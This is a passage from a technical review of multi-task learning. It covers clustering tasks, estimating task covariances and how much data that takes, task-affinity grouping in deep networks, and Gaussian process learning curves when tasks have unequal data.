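This is the penalty tr(WΩ⁻¹Wᵀ) from the previous section with a restricted Ω. For four schools in two clusters of two, setting ε_M, ε_B and ε_W to 1, 2 and 10 gives a correlation of 0.76 between schools in the same cluster and 0.29 between schools in different clusters. If ε_M equals ε_B, the correlation between schools in different clusters is zero, so Ω is block-diagonal.

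When the clusters are unknown, the method must choose Omega from a finite but enormous set, which has one matrix for each way of dividing the tasks. Jacob and colleagues replace this set with a larger, convex one. It contains every matrix that has the right trace and eigenvalues between two limits, and the chosen matrix is applied to the tasks' differences from the overall average. The result may not correspond to any division into groups, but the problem is now convex, so the optimizer's starting point no longer matters.

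They tested this on two artificial clusters of two tasks each, with 30 features. The clusters were far apart: the variance of the cluster centres' active features was 900, compared with 16 for the differences within a cluster. In each cluster, one task had five times as many examples as the other. With 28 examples in total (about 12 for the larger task in each cluster and 2 for the smaller), no method found the clusters. With 50, the convex method found them partially, while a method that alternated between fitting the weights and clustering them failed completely. With more examples, the alternating method recovered the clusters perfectly and predicted better than the convex method, whose blurred clusters had become a handicap.

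A model can predict well without finding the correct clusters. Jacob and colleagues also predicted which short protein fragments bind to each of 35 immune-system molecules. On the 10 molecules with fewer than 200 known binders, the cluster method had the lowest error, at 8.71%, compared with 11.62% for separate models and 26.53% for one pooled model. A method that assumes only that the weights lie in a low-dimensional space had an error of 9.20%, which differs from the cluster method's error by less than the reported uncertainty of either. The Omega that the cluster method learned did not match the families of molecules that vaccine researchers already knew.

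Convex methods can also reintroduce early errors. *Multi-task learning via robust regularized clustering with non-convex group penalties* (2024) describes a design in which each task has its own cluster centre, and a penalty pulls the centres of similar tasks together until some coincide. The penalty applies only to pairs of tasks that are near neighbours according to separately fitted models. If noise prevents two related tasks from being identified as neighbours, the penalty does not pull their centres together directly.

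### Inferring the number of clusters

A Dirichlet process is a prior over clusterings that does not fix the number of clusters. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2007), in *Multi-Task Learning for Classification with Dirichlet Process Priors*, used one to decide which classification tasks should share data. Under this prior, a task joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of tasks already in it, or starts a new cluster with probability proportional to a parameter *a*. As *a* approaches zero, all tasks end up in one cluster and their data is pooled, while as *a* grows without limit, every task gets its own cluster and is learned separately.

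The model then updates these probabilities using the data, but with few examples the choice of a still matters. For 139 tasks, the expected number of clusters before using any data is about 5.5 if a = 1 and about 17 if a = 5. Xue and colleagues therefore also put a prior on a and average over its possible values.

One of their tests used radar data from 29 fields, and the task in each field was to tell landmines from clutter using 9 features. Fifteen fields had dense foliage, and the others were bare earth or desert. Peltonen notes that the method found roughly these two clusters. *Learning Task Relatedness via Dirichlet Process Priors for Linear Regression Models* (Hermkes, Kuehn and Riggelsen, 2012) applied the same kind of prior to the London schools and used a hierarchical clustering algorithm to approximate the calculation.

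A model that infers the number of clusters must still describe each one. In *Flexible Modeling of Latent Task Structures in Multitask Learning*, Passos, Rai and colleagues (2012) warn that a model with a full covariance matrix for every cluster tends to overfit when there are fewer tasks than features. Their alternative uses a small number of patterns to describe the variation within each cluster, and infers that number too. On 19 of the landmine fields, it classified 62.4% of the test examples correctly, compared with 53.8% for the full-covariance version and 52.9% for separate models.

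Passos and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason. Their rule about fewer tasks than features does not strictly apply to the landmine data, which have more tasks. But a 9-by-9 covariance matrix has 45 separate entries, and if the fields split evenly, each cluster has only about ten tasks from which to estimate them.

### Groups that overlap

Grouping tasks by the distance between their weights can separate closely related tasks. *Learning Task Grouping and Overlap in Multi-Task Learning* (Kumar and Daumé, 2012) gives the example of two tasks with weights w and −w. A distance-based method puts them in different clusters because their weights are far apart, even though either weight vector determines the other exactly. The same happens to tasks with a strong but imperfect negative correlation.

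Kumar and Daumé instead build every task from a small set of basis tasks. The weights are W = LS, where the k columns of L are the weights of the basis tasks, and each column of S contains the coefficients that combine them into one real task. A penalty sets most entries of S to zero. Tasks that use the same basis tasks form a group, and tasks from different groups can still share a basis task. Two tasks with weights w and −w can share a single basis task, with coefficients of 1 and −1.

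Kumar and Daumé compared methods on two artificial datasets, each with 30 tasks in three groups, and with 15 training examples and 20 features per task. The first dataset came from a 2011 study by Kang, Grauman and Sha and had separate groups. The typical error on it was 1.04 for independent models, 0.42 for that study's method, which uses strict groups, and 0.35 for the overlapping method. Kumar and Daumé generated the second dataset so that neighbouring groups shared a basis task, and the errors on it were 1.36, 0.80 and 0.64, in the same order. A method that treated all tasks as related, with no groups, had an error of 0.79 on the second dataset, so strict groups gave no benefit there.

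The strict method also did worse when the assumed number of groups was too high or too low. The overlapping method gave nearly the same error for any large enough k, because the penalty left the surplus basis tasks unused. It was less reliable at identifying the structure. Several tasks in the middle group, which overlapped with both of the others, drew on basis tasks that were not used to generate them.

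Its algorithm first fits every task separately, takes the k strongest patterns in the fitted weights as the initial basis tasks, and then alternates between updating S and L. Because the objective isn't convex, the final groups also depend on this starting point, so noise in the separate fits can influence them.

There is little evidence that clusters help for the London schools. Kumar and Daumé found the same error, 10.18 points, with strict groups and with no groups. Their method with overlapping groups had an error of 10.04, but none of the methods was significantly better than separate models, which had an error of 10.67. Passos and colleagues trained on a tenth of the students, about 11 per school. The mean squared error was 374.5 for their cluster model and 376.1 for a method that learns one set of features for all schools.

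### Recovering clusters from very small tasks

Clustering is hardest when no task has enough data to estimate its own weights. Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning for mixed linear regression*, worked out how much data is enough in a simplified case. Each task is a linear regression with p features, and its weights are exactly equal to one of k unknown vectors. They call tasks with very few examples light and those with more examples heavy, and their algorithm uses both:

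1. Use the light tasks to find the k-dimensional space that contains the unknown weight vectors.
2. Compare the heavy tasks within that space, sort them into k clusters, and estimate each cluster's weights roughly.
3. Assign further light tasks to the cluster that best explains their data, and use all the examples to refine the weights.

Step 1 works with only two examples per task. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, multiplying an example's input vector x by its output y gives an estimate of the task's weights that is very noisy but correct on average. The noise in two separate examples is independent. Multiplying their two estimates together therefore cancels the noise on average:

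E[y₁y₂x₁x₂ᵀ] = Σⱼ qⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ,

where wⱼ is the weight vector of cluster j and qⱼ is the share of tasks in it. The main directions of this matrix span the space containing all k vectors. No single task reveals much, but the average over many tasks does. About pk² examples in total are enough, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors.

Step 2 needs more examples per task because it compares individual tasks instead of averaging over them. Within the smaller space, each task has k unknown weights, and about k examples would be enough to estimate them. Deciding whether two tasks have the same weights requires only the distance between them, and about √k examples per task are enough for that. With fewer, no method can reliably tell whether two tasks have the same weights, even if it has only one pair to judge. Kong and colleagues' method needs about k^1.5 tasks with √k examples each.

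Light tasks have too few examples to be compared with one another, and the heavy tasks together have too few to find the space when p is large. With p = 256 and k = 16, the algorithm would need 64 heavy tasks with 4 examples each and about 65,000 examples from light tasks, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Learning a single task on its own would take about 256 examples. Once step 2 has produced rough weights for each cluster, about log k examples are enough to place a task, so step 3 can use light tasks again.

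The result depends on several conditions:

- All tasks in a cluster have identical weights.
- The number of clusters is known.
- The inputs have the same distribution in every task.
- The clusters are well separated, and none is very rare.

In the bounds Kong and colleagues prove, halving the smallest distance between clusters requires 4 times as many examples in each heavy task and 16 times as many in each task that step 3 uses. The number of examples for step 1 can rise by a factor of 64. They say that handling inputs whose covariance differs between tasks remains an open problem. Data from real schools would have such differences because their students differ. *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*, a 2020 follow-up, adapts the three steps to data with corrupted examples.

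### Grouping tasks in deep networks

The weights of separately trained deep networks are hard to compare, so researchers usually group tasks by how they affect one another during training. They want to know the gain, which is the percentage by which a task's test loss falls when the task is trained with a group instead of alone. A negative gain is called negative transfer.

In 2020, Standley and colleagues measured the gain from training two tasks together by training networks on pairs of tasks. They used the results to choose groups within a limit on computation, but this method would require training on 9,591 pairs for 139 tasks. *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (2026) recounts two of their warnings. The gain from training two tasks together was not positively correlated with how well a network trained on one could be adapted to the other (r was between −0.24 and −0.12 in four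 vision settings). The gains also changed with the size of the network and of the training set, so a grouping that works for one model may not suit another.

Fifty and colleagues reduced the computation needed in 2021 with Task-Affinity Grouping. The method trains one network on all the tasks, takes trial steps that each improve one task, and measures how each step changes the other tasks' losses. The average change is the affinity, and the method chooses groups with high affinities. But Fifty and colleagues constructed a simple case in which a higher affinity does not lead to a lower loss. They also found that affinities changed during training, and that a different learning rate or batch size could change which tasks belonged together.

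Recent methods avoid most of the trial steps by using gradients. In *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026) use the standard approximation that a small training step on task i with learning rate η lowers task j's loss by about η gᵢ·gⱼ, where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the two tasks' losses with respect to the shared weights. They divide this reduction by task j's loss to get an affinity score, using gradients that joint training already computes. The score varies greatly from step to step, so they average it over the whole training run.

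A group's score is the average over its pairs, which misses effects that appear only when three or more tasks train together. Ayman and colleagues therefore train a limited number of groups in full and measure their actual gains. They use these measurements to learn a curve that converts scores into gains, and then a correction that depends on which tasks are in the group. Their method predicted gains more accurately than earlier methods on several benchmarks and led to better groups. The correction is estimated from a small sample of groups, and they use regularisation and cross-validation to limit overfitting.

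Gradients are especially convenient for fine-tuning language models because the weights change little. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) uses gradients from the original model to estimate how well it would perform after fine-tuning on any combination of datasets. This takes seconds on ordinary processors, even for models with billions of weights. The paper then uses the estimates to divide the datasets into groups. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) estimates performance on random subsets of tasks, combines the results into a table of affinities, and groups the tasks by solving a convex clustering problem. The user still has to choose the number of clusters.

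*ChemOPD* (2026) groups chemistry tasks to train specialist models. To compare two tasks, it calculates one task's gradient on training examples and the other's on a separate validation set. It uses only the angle between the gradients, so tasks with large gradients do not dominate the grouping.

*Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) uses about 10 examples per task to cluster many single-task adapters and merge them into a few that fit on a phone. The method moves an adapter to another cluster, merges the adapters in that cluster, and keeps the change if the loss on the moved task's examples falls. With only 10 examples, the loss can easily fall by chance, and the check doesn't measure any harm to the other tasks in the new cluster.

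*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) compares gradients between tasks that each involve predicting a property of chemical compounds. It recommends that two tasks share at least 40% of their compounds, because below 30% the affinities are indistinguishable from noise. This is the same trade-off as in the previous section, since shared inputs make a relation easier to measure but can leave less to gain from it. The affinities were fairly consistent across networks that learn their own features, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.81, but the correlations were only 0.38 to 0.46 for models with fixed descriptions of the compounds. Grouping tasks by affinity improved performance by a little over 3% compared with random groups.

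## How much data does it take to learn the relations?

Omega has T(T + 1)/2 separate entries, or 55 for 10 tasks and 9,730 for the 139 London schools. The weight covariance C has p(p + 1)/2, or 378 for the 27 input columns of the school data. The 15,362 students outnumber both, but the number of students doesn't measure how much data there is for learning the relations, because each student's score gives information about the weights at one school, and a model can find a relation between two schools only by comparing their weights.

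### What counts as an observation

In a linear model of the school data, the correlation between two schools is estimated from 27 pairs of weights, one for each feature. Doubling the number of students makes the weights more precise but adds no pairs. With a single feature, as in Zhang and Yeung's three lines, the correlation would be 1 or −1 even with a million examples per task.

Each task is only one observation for C, so Omega is easiest to estimate with few tasks and many features, and C with many tasks and few features. The school data suit C much better, but some other problems suit Omega. Zhang and Li's *Transfer Learning for Ridge Regression with Random Coefficients* studies regressions with many small effects, and measures how informative a source dataset is by the correlation between its weights and the target task's weights. With 10,000 known, independent weights for each of two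 unrelated tasks, the standard error of their correlation would be only 0.01.

Correlated observations provide less information than independent ones. *Empirical Bayes for correlated Gaussian sequence model* (2026) examines how well a method can learn the distribution from which n hidden quantities are drawn, given noisy observations of them. The effective sample size is n if the noise is independent, but it falls to 1 if the noise is perfectly correlated, which makes estimating the distribution impossible. Similarly, if a flaw in an exam distorted one weight by the same amount at every school, adding more schools would not average the distortion out.

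### Ten unrelated tasks

Suppose ten tasks are unrelated and 20 weights for each are known exactly. The weights are independent and have variance 1. The true correlation between any two tasks is zero, but the correlation computed from their 20 weights varies around zero with a standard error of 1/√19, or about 0.23. Of the 45 pairs of tasks, about two on average will have a correlation beyond ±0.44, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and the largest correlation is typically about 0.5 in size.

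The tasks are unrelated, but if the model uses a correlation of 0.5 to predict one task's weights from the other's, it calculates a remaining variance of 0.75. The actual average squared error is 1.25, compared with 1 if the model had not used the other task.

The error is much larger if the weights are not independent. If the 20 weights come in four blocks of five identical values, each pair of tasks is compared on only four independent values. The standard error rises to 0.58, and the largest of the 45 correlations is typically about 0.98. Adding tasks also increases the largest error, because there are more pairs that can correlate by chance. For 139 unrelated schools with 27 independent weights each, the largest of the 9,591 correlations would typically be about 0.7. To bring the largest of the original 45 correlations down to 0.1, the model would need about 590 independent weights per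 task.

The eigenvalues of Omega show how these errors combine. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one pattern across the tasks, such as the first five tasks having high weights when the other five have low ones. In the example all ten true eigenvalues are 1, so no pattern is stronger than any other. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes what happens to the eigenvalues of an estimated covariance matrix when the true one is the identity. As Chakraborty and Xue (2026) explain in *Empirical Bayes data integration for multi-response regression*, they spread over the range from

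(1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)²,

where c is the size of the matrix divided by the number of observations. With 10 tasks and 20 weights, c is 0.5 and the range is about 0.09 to 2.9. The law is exact only for very large matrices, and in a 10-by-10 matrix the extremes usually fall somewhat inside these limits. Even so, one pattern can appear to have many times the variance of another when they are equally strong. A real pattern with a variance of 1.5 would be hard to tell from chance. With 1,000 weights, the range would narrow to 0.81 to 1.21.

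For 139 unrelated schools and 27 weights, the estimated Omega has rank at most 27, so at least 112 of its eigenvalues are zero. By the law, the others lie between about 1.6 and 10.7.

Eigenvalues that are too small are especially harmful because MTRL and the Gaussian process both use the inverse of Omega. A pattern can look almost impossible by chance, and the inverse then penalises it heavily. If a 10-by-10 covariance matrix is estimated from 20 observations, the inverse of the estimate is on average 20/9, or about 2.2, times the true inverse. Chakraborty and Xue give the standard correction for this bias.

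### Noise in the weights

A real model has to estimate the weights from examples, which adds a second kind of error. Let v be the variance of the true weights and r their correlation between two tasks. Let s be the variance of the estimation noise and q its correlation between the tasks. With many weights, the correlation between the estimated weights approaches

(rv + qs)/(v + s).

If the noise is independent, q is zero and the estimated correlation moves towards zero. Suppose each task has 20 independent features with variance 1, true weights with variance 0.05, and output noise with variance 1, so that the features explain half of the variance in the outputs. With n examples, the error in each weight estimated by ordinary least squares has variance 1/(n − 21). The table shows the estimated correlation when the true correlation is 0.8.

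| Examples per task | Noise variance of a weight | Correlation between estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 41 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 221 | 0.005 | 0.73 |

More features would not remove this bias if the noise in each weight stayed the same. With 41 examples per task and very many features of this kind, a model's estimate of the correlation would be very precise but still biased, at 0.40. With only 20 weights, the estimate also has a standard error of about 0.2, so a strong relation could look weaker than the largest chance correlation among ten unrelated tasks. If the noise variance is known, dividing the estimate by v/(v + s) corrects the bias, but it increases the random error by the same factor as the estimate, which is two in this case.

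Noise that two tasks share has the opposite effect. Suppose the tasks are to predict the same students' scores in two exams taken on the same day. An illness unrelated to the input features may lower a student's scores in both. If the true weights are unrelated, their variance equals the noise variance, and the noise has a correlation of 0.6 between tasks, the estimated weights will have a correlation of about 0.3. Adding features reduces the model's uncertainty around this false value. The Gaussian process of Bonilla and colleagues gives each task its own noise variance but has no noise covariance, so shared noise can distort its estimate of how the tasks are related.

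C has the same problem with noise, even when the noise is independent across tasks. Chakraborty and Xue study gene expression in several human tissues, treating each tissue as a task and using the same genetic variants as inputs for every task. They rescale the estimated weights so that the noise is independent with variance 1. The covariance of the rescaled weights is then the identity matrix plus a part that reflects real variation between tasks, so subtracting the identity should leave only that part.

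The subtraction is unreliable when there are few tasks. If there are twice as many tasks as features and no real variation between tasks, the eigenvalues fall between 0.09 and 2.9 under the Marchenko-Pastur law. Subtracting 1 gives estimated variances from about −0.9 to 1.9, although the true variances are all zero and a variance can't be negative.

### What a correct C would achieve

Jin and colleagues give a fuller account of how many tasks it takes to estimate C. They use a random-effects model, in which each task follows the linear model y = Xw + noise and its weights w are drawn at random with mean zero and covariance C/p, where p is the number of features. Dividing by p stops the total variance of the weights from growing with p.

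For a new task with n examples, they use generalised ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

(1/n)‖y − Xw‖² + λ wᵀA⁻¹w.

Ordinary ridge regression sets A to the identity matrix, which penalises every weight equally. A different A changes the penalty in each direction of weight space. Jin and colleagues found that setting A to the true C minimises the expected prediction error on the new task when λ = pσ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance.

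With this choice, the method is the same as Konobeev and colleagues' formula for a new school with an average weight vector of zero. They derived the formula by assuming that the weights are Gaussian. Jin and colleagues' theorem makes assumptions only about the weights' mean and covariance and holds for any number of features and examples, but it compares the true C only with other ridge penalties. Jin and colleagues also show that if an estimate of C approaches the true C as the data grow, the error on a new task approaches the error with the true C.

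### How many tasks C needs

Researchers usually estimate C by maximum likelihood, but Jin and colleagues show that the problem can have misleading local solutions. In their simulations, starting the search from the identity matrix worked well, while starting from random matrices often led to poor predictions. Konobeev and colleagues used the EM algorithm to maximise the likelihood in their experiments. As the number of tasks grew, the error on a new task reached a lower bound that they had proved for every algorithm.

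Jin and colleagues propose a simpler estimate, based on products of outputs. For two different examples i and j in the same task, the expected value of yᵢyⱼ is

xᵢᵀCxⱼ/p.

Each pair of examples therefore gives one noisy equation for C, much as Kong and colleagues used pairs of examples to find the space containing the cluster weights. The method fits C to all these products by least squares, after allowing for the noise variance in the squared outputs. The problem is convex along the natural paths between covariance matrices, so a suitable search cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

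They prove that the error in C is at most of the order of √(p²/T). For the estimate to become accurate as the problem grows, the number of tasks must grow faster than the square of the number of features. In the school data p² is 729, about five times the number of schools. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the bound leaves out a constant.

The proof also requires some proportion of the tasks to have clearly more examples than features. If that proportion shrinks towards zero, p² must be small compared with the number of large tasks, and the small ones no longer help to satisfy the condition. Having barely enough examples is not much better. When all tasks are the same size, the bound is about 420 times as large with 1.23 examples per feature as with 4. (What happens when task sizes are very unequal is the subject of the next section.)

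The first simulation suggests that the method doesn't need the large tasks that the proof requires. It used 128 features and 100 examples per task, so no task met the proof's requirement. In the true C, every feature had a variance of 16 and covaried only with its immediate neighbours. The error in C is the square root of the sum of squared errors in its entries.

| Training tasks | Error in C | Prediction error on a new task |
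|---|---|---|
| 100 | 366.5 | 16.93 |
| 500 | 184.2 | 13.24 |
| 1,000 | 136.6 | 9.01 |
| 5,000 | 63.1 | 6.23 |
| 10,000 | 42.0 | 5.93 |

With the true C, the prediction error would be 5.85. Ordinary ridge regression, with A set to the identity, had an error of between 9.7 and 9.9. With 100 tasks, the learned C gave an error about 70% higher than ridge regression did. The true C has a size of about 198 by the same measure, so a matrix of zeros would have been closer to it than the estimate from 100 tasks was. The learned C began to give a lower error than ridge regression somewhere between 500 and 1,000 tasks. With 10,000 tasks, it was almost as good as the true C, even though p² was still larger than the number of tasks.

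Most of the benefit in this simulation comes from learning the scale of the weights, a single number. The identity matrix assumes a variance of 1, but the true variance is 16. Setting A to 16 times the identity corrects the variance without including any relations, and the paper's risk formula then gives a prediction error of about 6.4. The learned C doesn't beat this until somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 tasks, and even the true C would reduce the error by less than a tenth. Learning the relations would help more if C had a few strong directions instead of weak links between neighbouring features.

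### Fewer tasks when most covariances are zero

About p² tasks are needed when every entry of C has to be estimated. For the case where most off-diagonal entries are zero, Jin and colleagues add a penalty on the size of those entries, which sets many of the estimates to zero. The error is then of the order of √((p + s) log p / T), where s is the number of nonzero off-diagonal entries. In their simulated C, s is 254, so the quantity to compare with the number of tasks falls from p² = 16,384 to (p + s) log p, which is about 1,850.

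With this penalty, training on 1,000 tasks of 50 examples each gave results comparable to training on 10,000 tasks without it. Giving 200 of the 1,000 tasks 150 examples each made the predictions slightly better.

The theorem does not fully match this experiment. It replaces the requirement for large tasks with a condition on each task's inputs, but no task with fewer examples than features can satisfy that condition as the paper states it. In such a task, some combinations of weights don't affect the outputs, so the task provides no information about them. These combinations differ between tasks, so the method may need only a condition on the average over tasks.

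Sparsity is also hard to check. Chakraborty and Xue argue that gene expression data may not be sparse or low-rank. Their method assumes neither and works when there are fewer tasks than features. It keeps the patterns in the estimated covariance but adjusts their variances, which is a form of shrinkage. Their theory shows how to find the best adjustment for improving the weights of the training tasks, given patterns that may be wrong. This is a different problem from recovering C. The method also requires every task to use the same inputs and have more examples than features.

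### Weights that lie near a shared subspace

Another way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume that the weights of all tasks lie in or near a k-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional weight space. With p = 100 and k = 10, describing the subspace takes k(p − k) = 900 numbers, compared with 5,050 for a full C.

The number of tasks can then grow with pk instead of p². *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) proves that transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can learn such a subspace from on the order of pk/R² training tasks, where R measures the strength of the signal. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (2026) establishes minimax rates for estimating a shared subspace in linear regression and classification, which are the rates at which the worst-case error of the best possible method falls.

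Both the usefulness of the subspace and the difficulty of finding it depend on how much of the variation in the weights lies inside it. Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, set the variance of the weights to 1 in each direction inside the subspace and to φ in each direction outside it. The share of the total variance inside is

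k/(k + φ(p − k)).

They call φ "task diversity", but it does not measure the number of distinct training tasks. Even a small φ can matter a lot because many directions lie outside the subspace. With p = 100, k = 10 and φ = 0.2, each outside direction has a fifth of the variance of an inside direction, but the 90 outside directions together account for 64% of the total variance.

In their first simulation, φ was 0.02, so 85% of the variance was inside the subspace. They trained on 100, 500 or 2,000 tasks, with 50 or 100 examples each, and measured the largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces. The angle shrank with more tasks and with more examples per task. Predictions on a new task with 70 training examples also improved. They were better than those of the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, when it was trained only on the new task's data.

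Next, they fixed the training set at 100 tasks with 50 examples each and varied φ. The table gives the average R², the proportion of variance in a new task's outputs that the predictions explained.

| φ | Share of variance inside the subspace | R² on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 36% | 0.65 |
| 0.15 | 43% | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 53% | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 85% | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.92 |

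At φ = 0.15 and 0.20, the largest angle was most often close to 90 degrees, which Datta and colleagues interpret as little or no recovery of the subspace. But the largest angle describes only the worst of the ten directions, so an estimate with an angle of 90 degrees has missed at least one direction completely and may have found the others.

They attribute the fall in R² to poor recovery of the subspace. Poor recovery can explain only part of the fall, because a larger φ also makes the new task harder. The new task has 100 weights, and when much of their variance lies outside the subspace, 70 examples are too few to estimate them well. For a method that knows the true C and has 70 examples, a standard approximation gives an R² of about 0.95 at φ = 0.01 and 0.75 at φ = 0.20. By this estimate, about three quarters of the fall in the table would occur even if the model had learned the relations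 perfectly.

Datta and colleagues also checked whether the effect came from the larger total variance at high φ. They held the total at about 11.8 and changed k and φ together, so that the subspace contained 85%, 42% or 17% of the variance. The subspace became harder to find as its share fell. Predictions were about equally accurate at 85% and 42%, and much worse at 17%.

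## What happens when some tasks have far more data than others?

A drug company may run a quick test on 20,000 molecules and an accurate one on only 100, because accurate tests are expensive. It would like the quick test's data to make up for the missing accurate data. How much the quick test can help depends on the correlation r between the two tasks, and its help is limited even when the model uses the correct r.

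### Unlimited data on the other task

Chai (2009), in *Generalization Errors and Learning Curves for Regression with Multi-task Gaussian Processes*, derived the limit for the Gaussian process of Bonilla and colleagues. Suppose task 1 has no data and task 2 has many noisy measurements. Let v be the variance of task 1's function at some input before any data arrive, and let u be the variance that would remain after the measurements if the two tasks were identical. For identical tasks, the measurements reduce the variance by v − u. For tasks with correlation r, every covariance between the test point and the training points is multiplied by r. The conditioning formula uses these covariances twice, so the reduction is r²(v − u). The remaining variance is

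v − r²(v − u) = (1 − r²)v + r²u.

As data on task 2 accumulate, u falls to zero and the remaining variance approaches (1 − r²)v. This is the same result as in the two-school example, but it now holds at every input of a function.

| r | Lowest possible variance | Lowest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% of v | 95% of the original |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |
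| 0.95 | 10% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |

A little data on task 1 can help more than unlimited data on task 2. If the noise variance is 5% of v, one measurement of task 1 reduces the variance at that input to 4.8% of v. Unlimited data on task 2 can match this only if r is at least 0.976. A model that uses the wrong covariance cannot get below the limit on average, because the correct covariance gives the lowest expected error.

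### Another task's examples as noisy examples

Chai also shows that data on task 2 are equivalent to noisier data on task 1. As before, task 2's function is r times task 1's plus an independent function g. Dividing a measurement of task 2 by r therefore gives a measurement of task 1 with two errors, one from g and one from the original noise, magnified by the division. If v is 1 and the noise variance is 0.05, a measurement of task 2 is equivalent to a measurement of task 1 with a noise variance of 0.30 when r = 0.9, and 3.2 when r = 0.5.

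Because g is a function of the input, measurements at similar inputs have nearly the same error from g, so this error does not average out over many measurements as ordinary noise does. Chai calculated the variance of independent noise that would be at least as harmful, and found that the variance per measurement grows in proportion to the number of measurements of task 2. With ten times as many measurements, each would have ten times the noise variance, so together they would be no more informative than before.

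When task 1 has some data of its own, its error is at least a weighted average of two other errors. The error from treating task 2's data as task 1's own has weight r², and the error from ignoring task 2 has weight 1 − r². For example, if these errors are 0.1 and 0.4, and r = 0.7, task 1's error is at least 0.25. In Chai's simulations, with up to 300 examples in total, the actual error was close to this bound.

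### Why the help fades as a task's own data grow

Ashton and Sollich (2012), in *Learning curves for multi-task Gaussian process regression*, extended the analysis to any number of tasks. A learning curve shows how the average error falls as the number of examples grows. To approximate it, they split each function into independent patterns, from broad trends to fine detail, and let λᵢ be the variance of pattern i under the input covariance k. The average error on task t is then approximately

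εₜ = Σᵢ [(Ω⁻¹/λᵢ + D)⁻¹]ₜₜ,

where D is a diagonal matrix with the entry nₛ/(σₛ² + εₛ) for each task s, and σₛ² is that task's noise variance. The term Ω⁻¹/λᵢ represents the prior information about pattern i, and D represents the information from the data. Inverting their sum gives the variance that remains. The errors appear on both sides, so a computer has to solve the T equations together.

A single pattern shows why other tasks stop helping. Suppose its variance and the noise variance are both 1, and we know task 2 exactly. Task 2 is then worth r²/(1 − r²) extra measurements of task 1, which is 0.33 for r = 0.5, 4.3 for r = 0.9 and 49 for r = 0.99. This number stays the same however much data task 1 has, so task 2 matters less as task 1 gets more data. The table shows how much knowing task 2 reduces the variance left after task 1's own measurements.

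| r | No measurements of task 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 96% | 82% | 33% |

For a pattern with variance λᵢ, the bonus is σ²/λᵢ times as large, where σ² is the noise variance, so weak patterns get the largest bonus. A task's own examples determine the strong patterns first, and after that task 2 mainly helps with the weak ones. In a smooth function, the variances of the patterns fall so quickly that the weak ones contribute almost nothing to the error. A rough function has many weak patterns whose contributions add up, so some of the benefit remains.

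For many tasks with one-dimensional inputs and the same correlation r between every pair, Ashton and Sollich's formula implies that sharing eventually multiplies the error by (1 − r)^(1/(2s + 2)), where s is the number of times the functions can be differentiated. With r = 0.8, the factor is 0.45 for functions that can't be differentiated, 0.67 for those that can be differentiated once, and 0.76 for those that can be differentiated twice. For infinitely smooth functions the factor is 1, and Ashton and Sollich call sharing asymptotically useless unless some tasks are perfectly correlated. Their simulations of two smooth tasks showed the same trend by 500 examples, though somewhat more weakly than the formula predicts.

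### Two hundred tasks

Many small tasks together can substitute for one large task. Ashton and Sollich simulated 200 tasks in which every pair had r² = 0.8 (r = 0.894). Each task behaves like the sum of a function shared by all the tasks, with variance r, and a function of its own, with variance 1 − r.

The learning curve has two stages. At first, examples from any task help to determine the common function, and the error on every task falls quickly towards 1 − r, or 0.106. With enough tasks, the error reaches this level while most tasks still have no examples. The remaining error comes from each task's own function, which can be learned only from that task's examples. This error falls slowly, and only once the total number of examples is comparable to the number of tasks.

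The plateau of 0.106 is lower than Chai's limit of 0.2 for the same r because the functions specific to each task average out over many tasks. With only one other task, a model can't separate the common function from that task's own function. Exact knowledge of nine other tasks would already lower the limit to 0.117.

All these results assume the model uses the covariance that generated the data. Ashton and Sollich leave to future work the case where a model has to learn the correlations.

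### Estimating the correlation from the small task

When the small task has no data, nothing in the training set shows how it is related to the large task. With a little data, we can estimate the correlation r between them, but only poorly. Suppose the small task has 10 measurements, at inputs far enough apart to be independent, and we know the large task's function exactly. If r is 0.5, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.25, even without noise. More data on the large task would not reduce this, because we could still compare the tasks at only 10 points. With 1,000 measurements of the small task, the standard error would be about 0.02, but the small task would then hardly need the large task's data.

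So the entries of Omega for small tasks are the least certain, although those tasks depend on them most. (The next section covers the harm that a wrong correlation can do.)

The large task also has the most influence over everything else the tasks share, including the input covariance k in a Gaussian process and the shared layers in a deep network. If the small task's function changes more quickly with the input than the large task's, the fitted k will suit the large task, and the error bars for the small one will be too narrow.

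### Weighting tasks by size

A common remedy is to divide each task's total loss by its number of examples, nₜ, as Zhang and Yeung's MTRL does, so that every task counts equally. The result then depends more heavily on the few examples in the smaller tasks. Suppose two tasks share a single parameter, such as an average, and have 10 and 1,000 examples with a noise variance of 1. If every example counts equally, the estimate is almost exactly the large task's average, with a variance of about 0.001. Weighting the tasks equally instead gives the midpoint of the two averages, with a variance of 0.025, which is what about 40 equally weighted examples would give.

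Whether the weighting is worthwhile depends on how much the tasks differ. If their true averages are δ apart, the unweighted value misses the small task's average by about δ, and the midpoint misses it by δ/2. The weighting improves the small task's estimate if δ is more than about 0.18. It always makes the large task's estimate worse, because it pulls that estimate away from an average that the task's own data already determined well.

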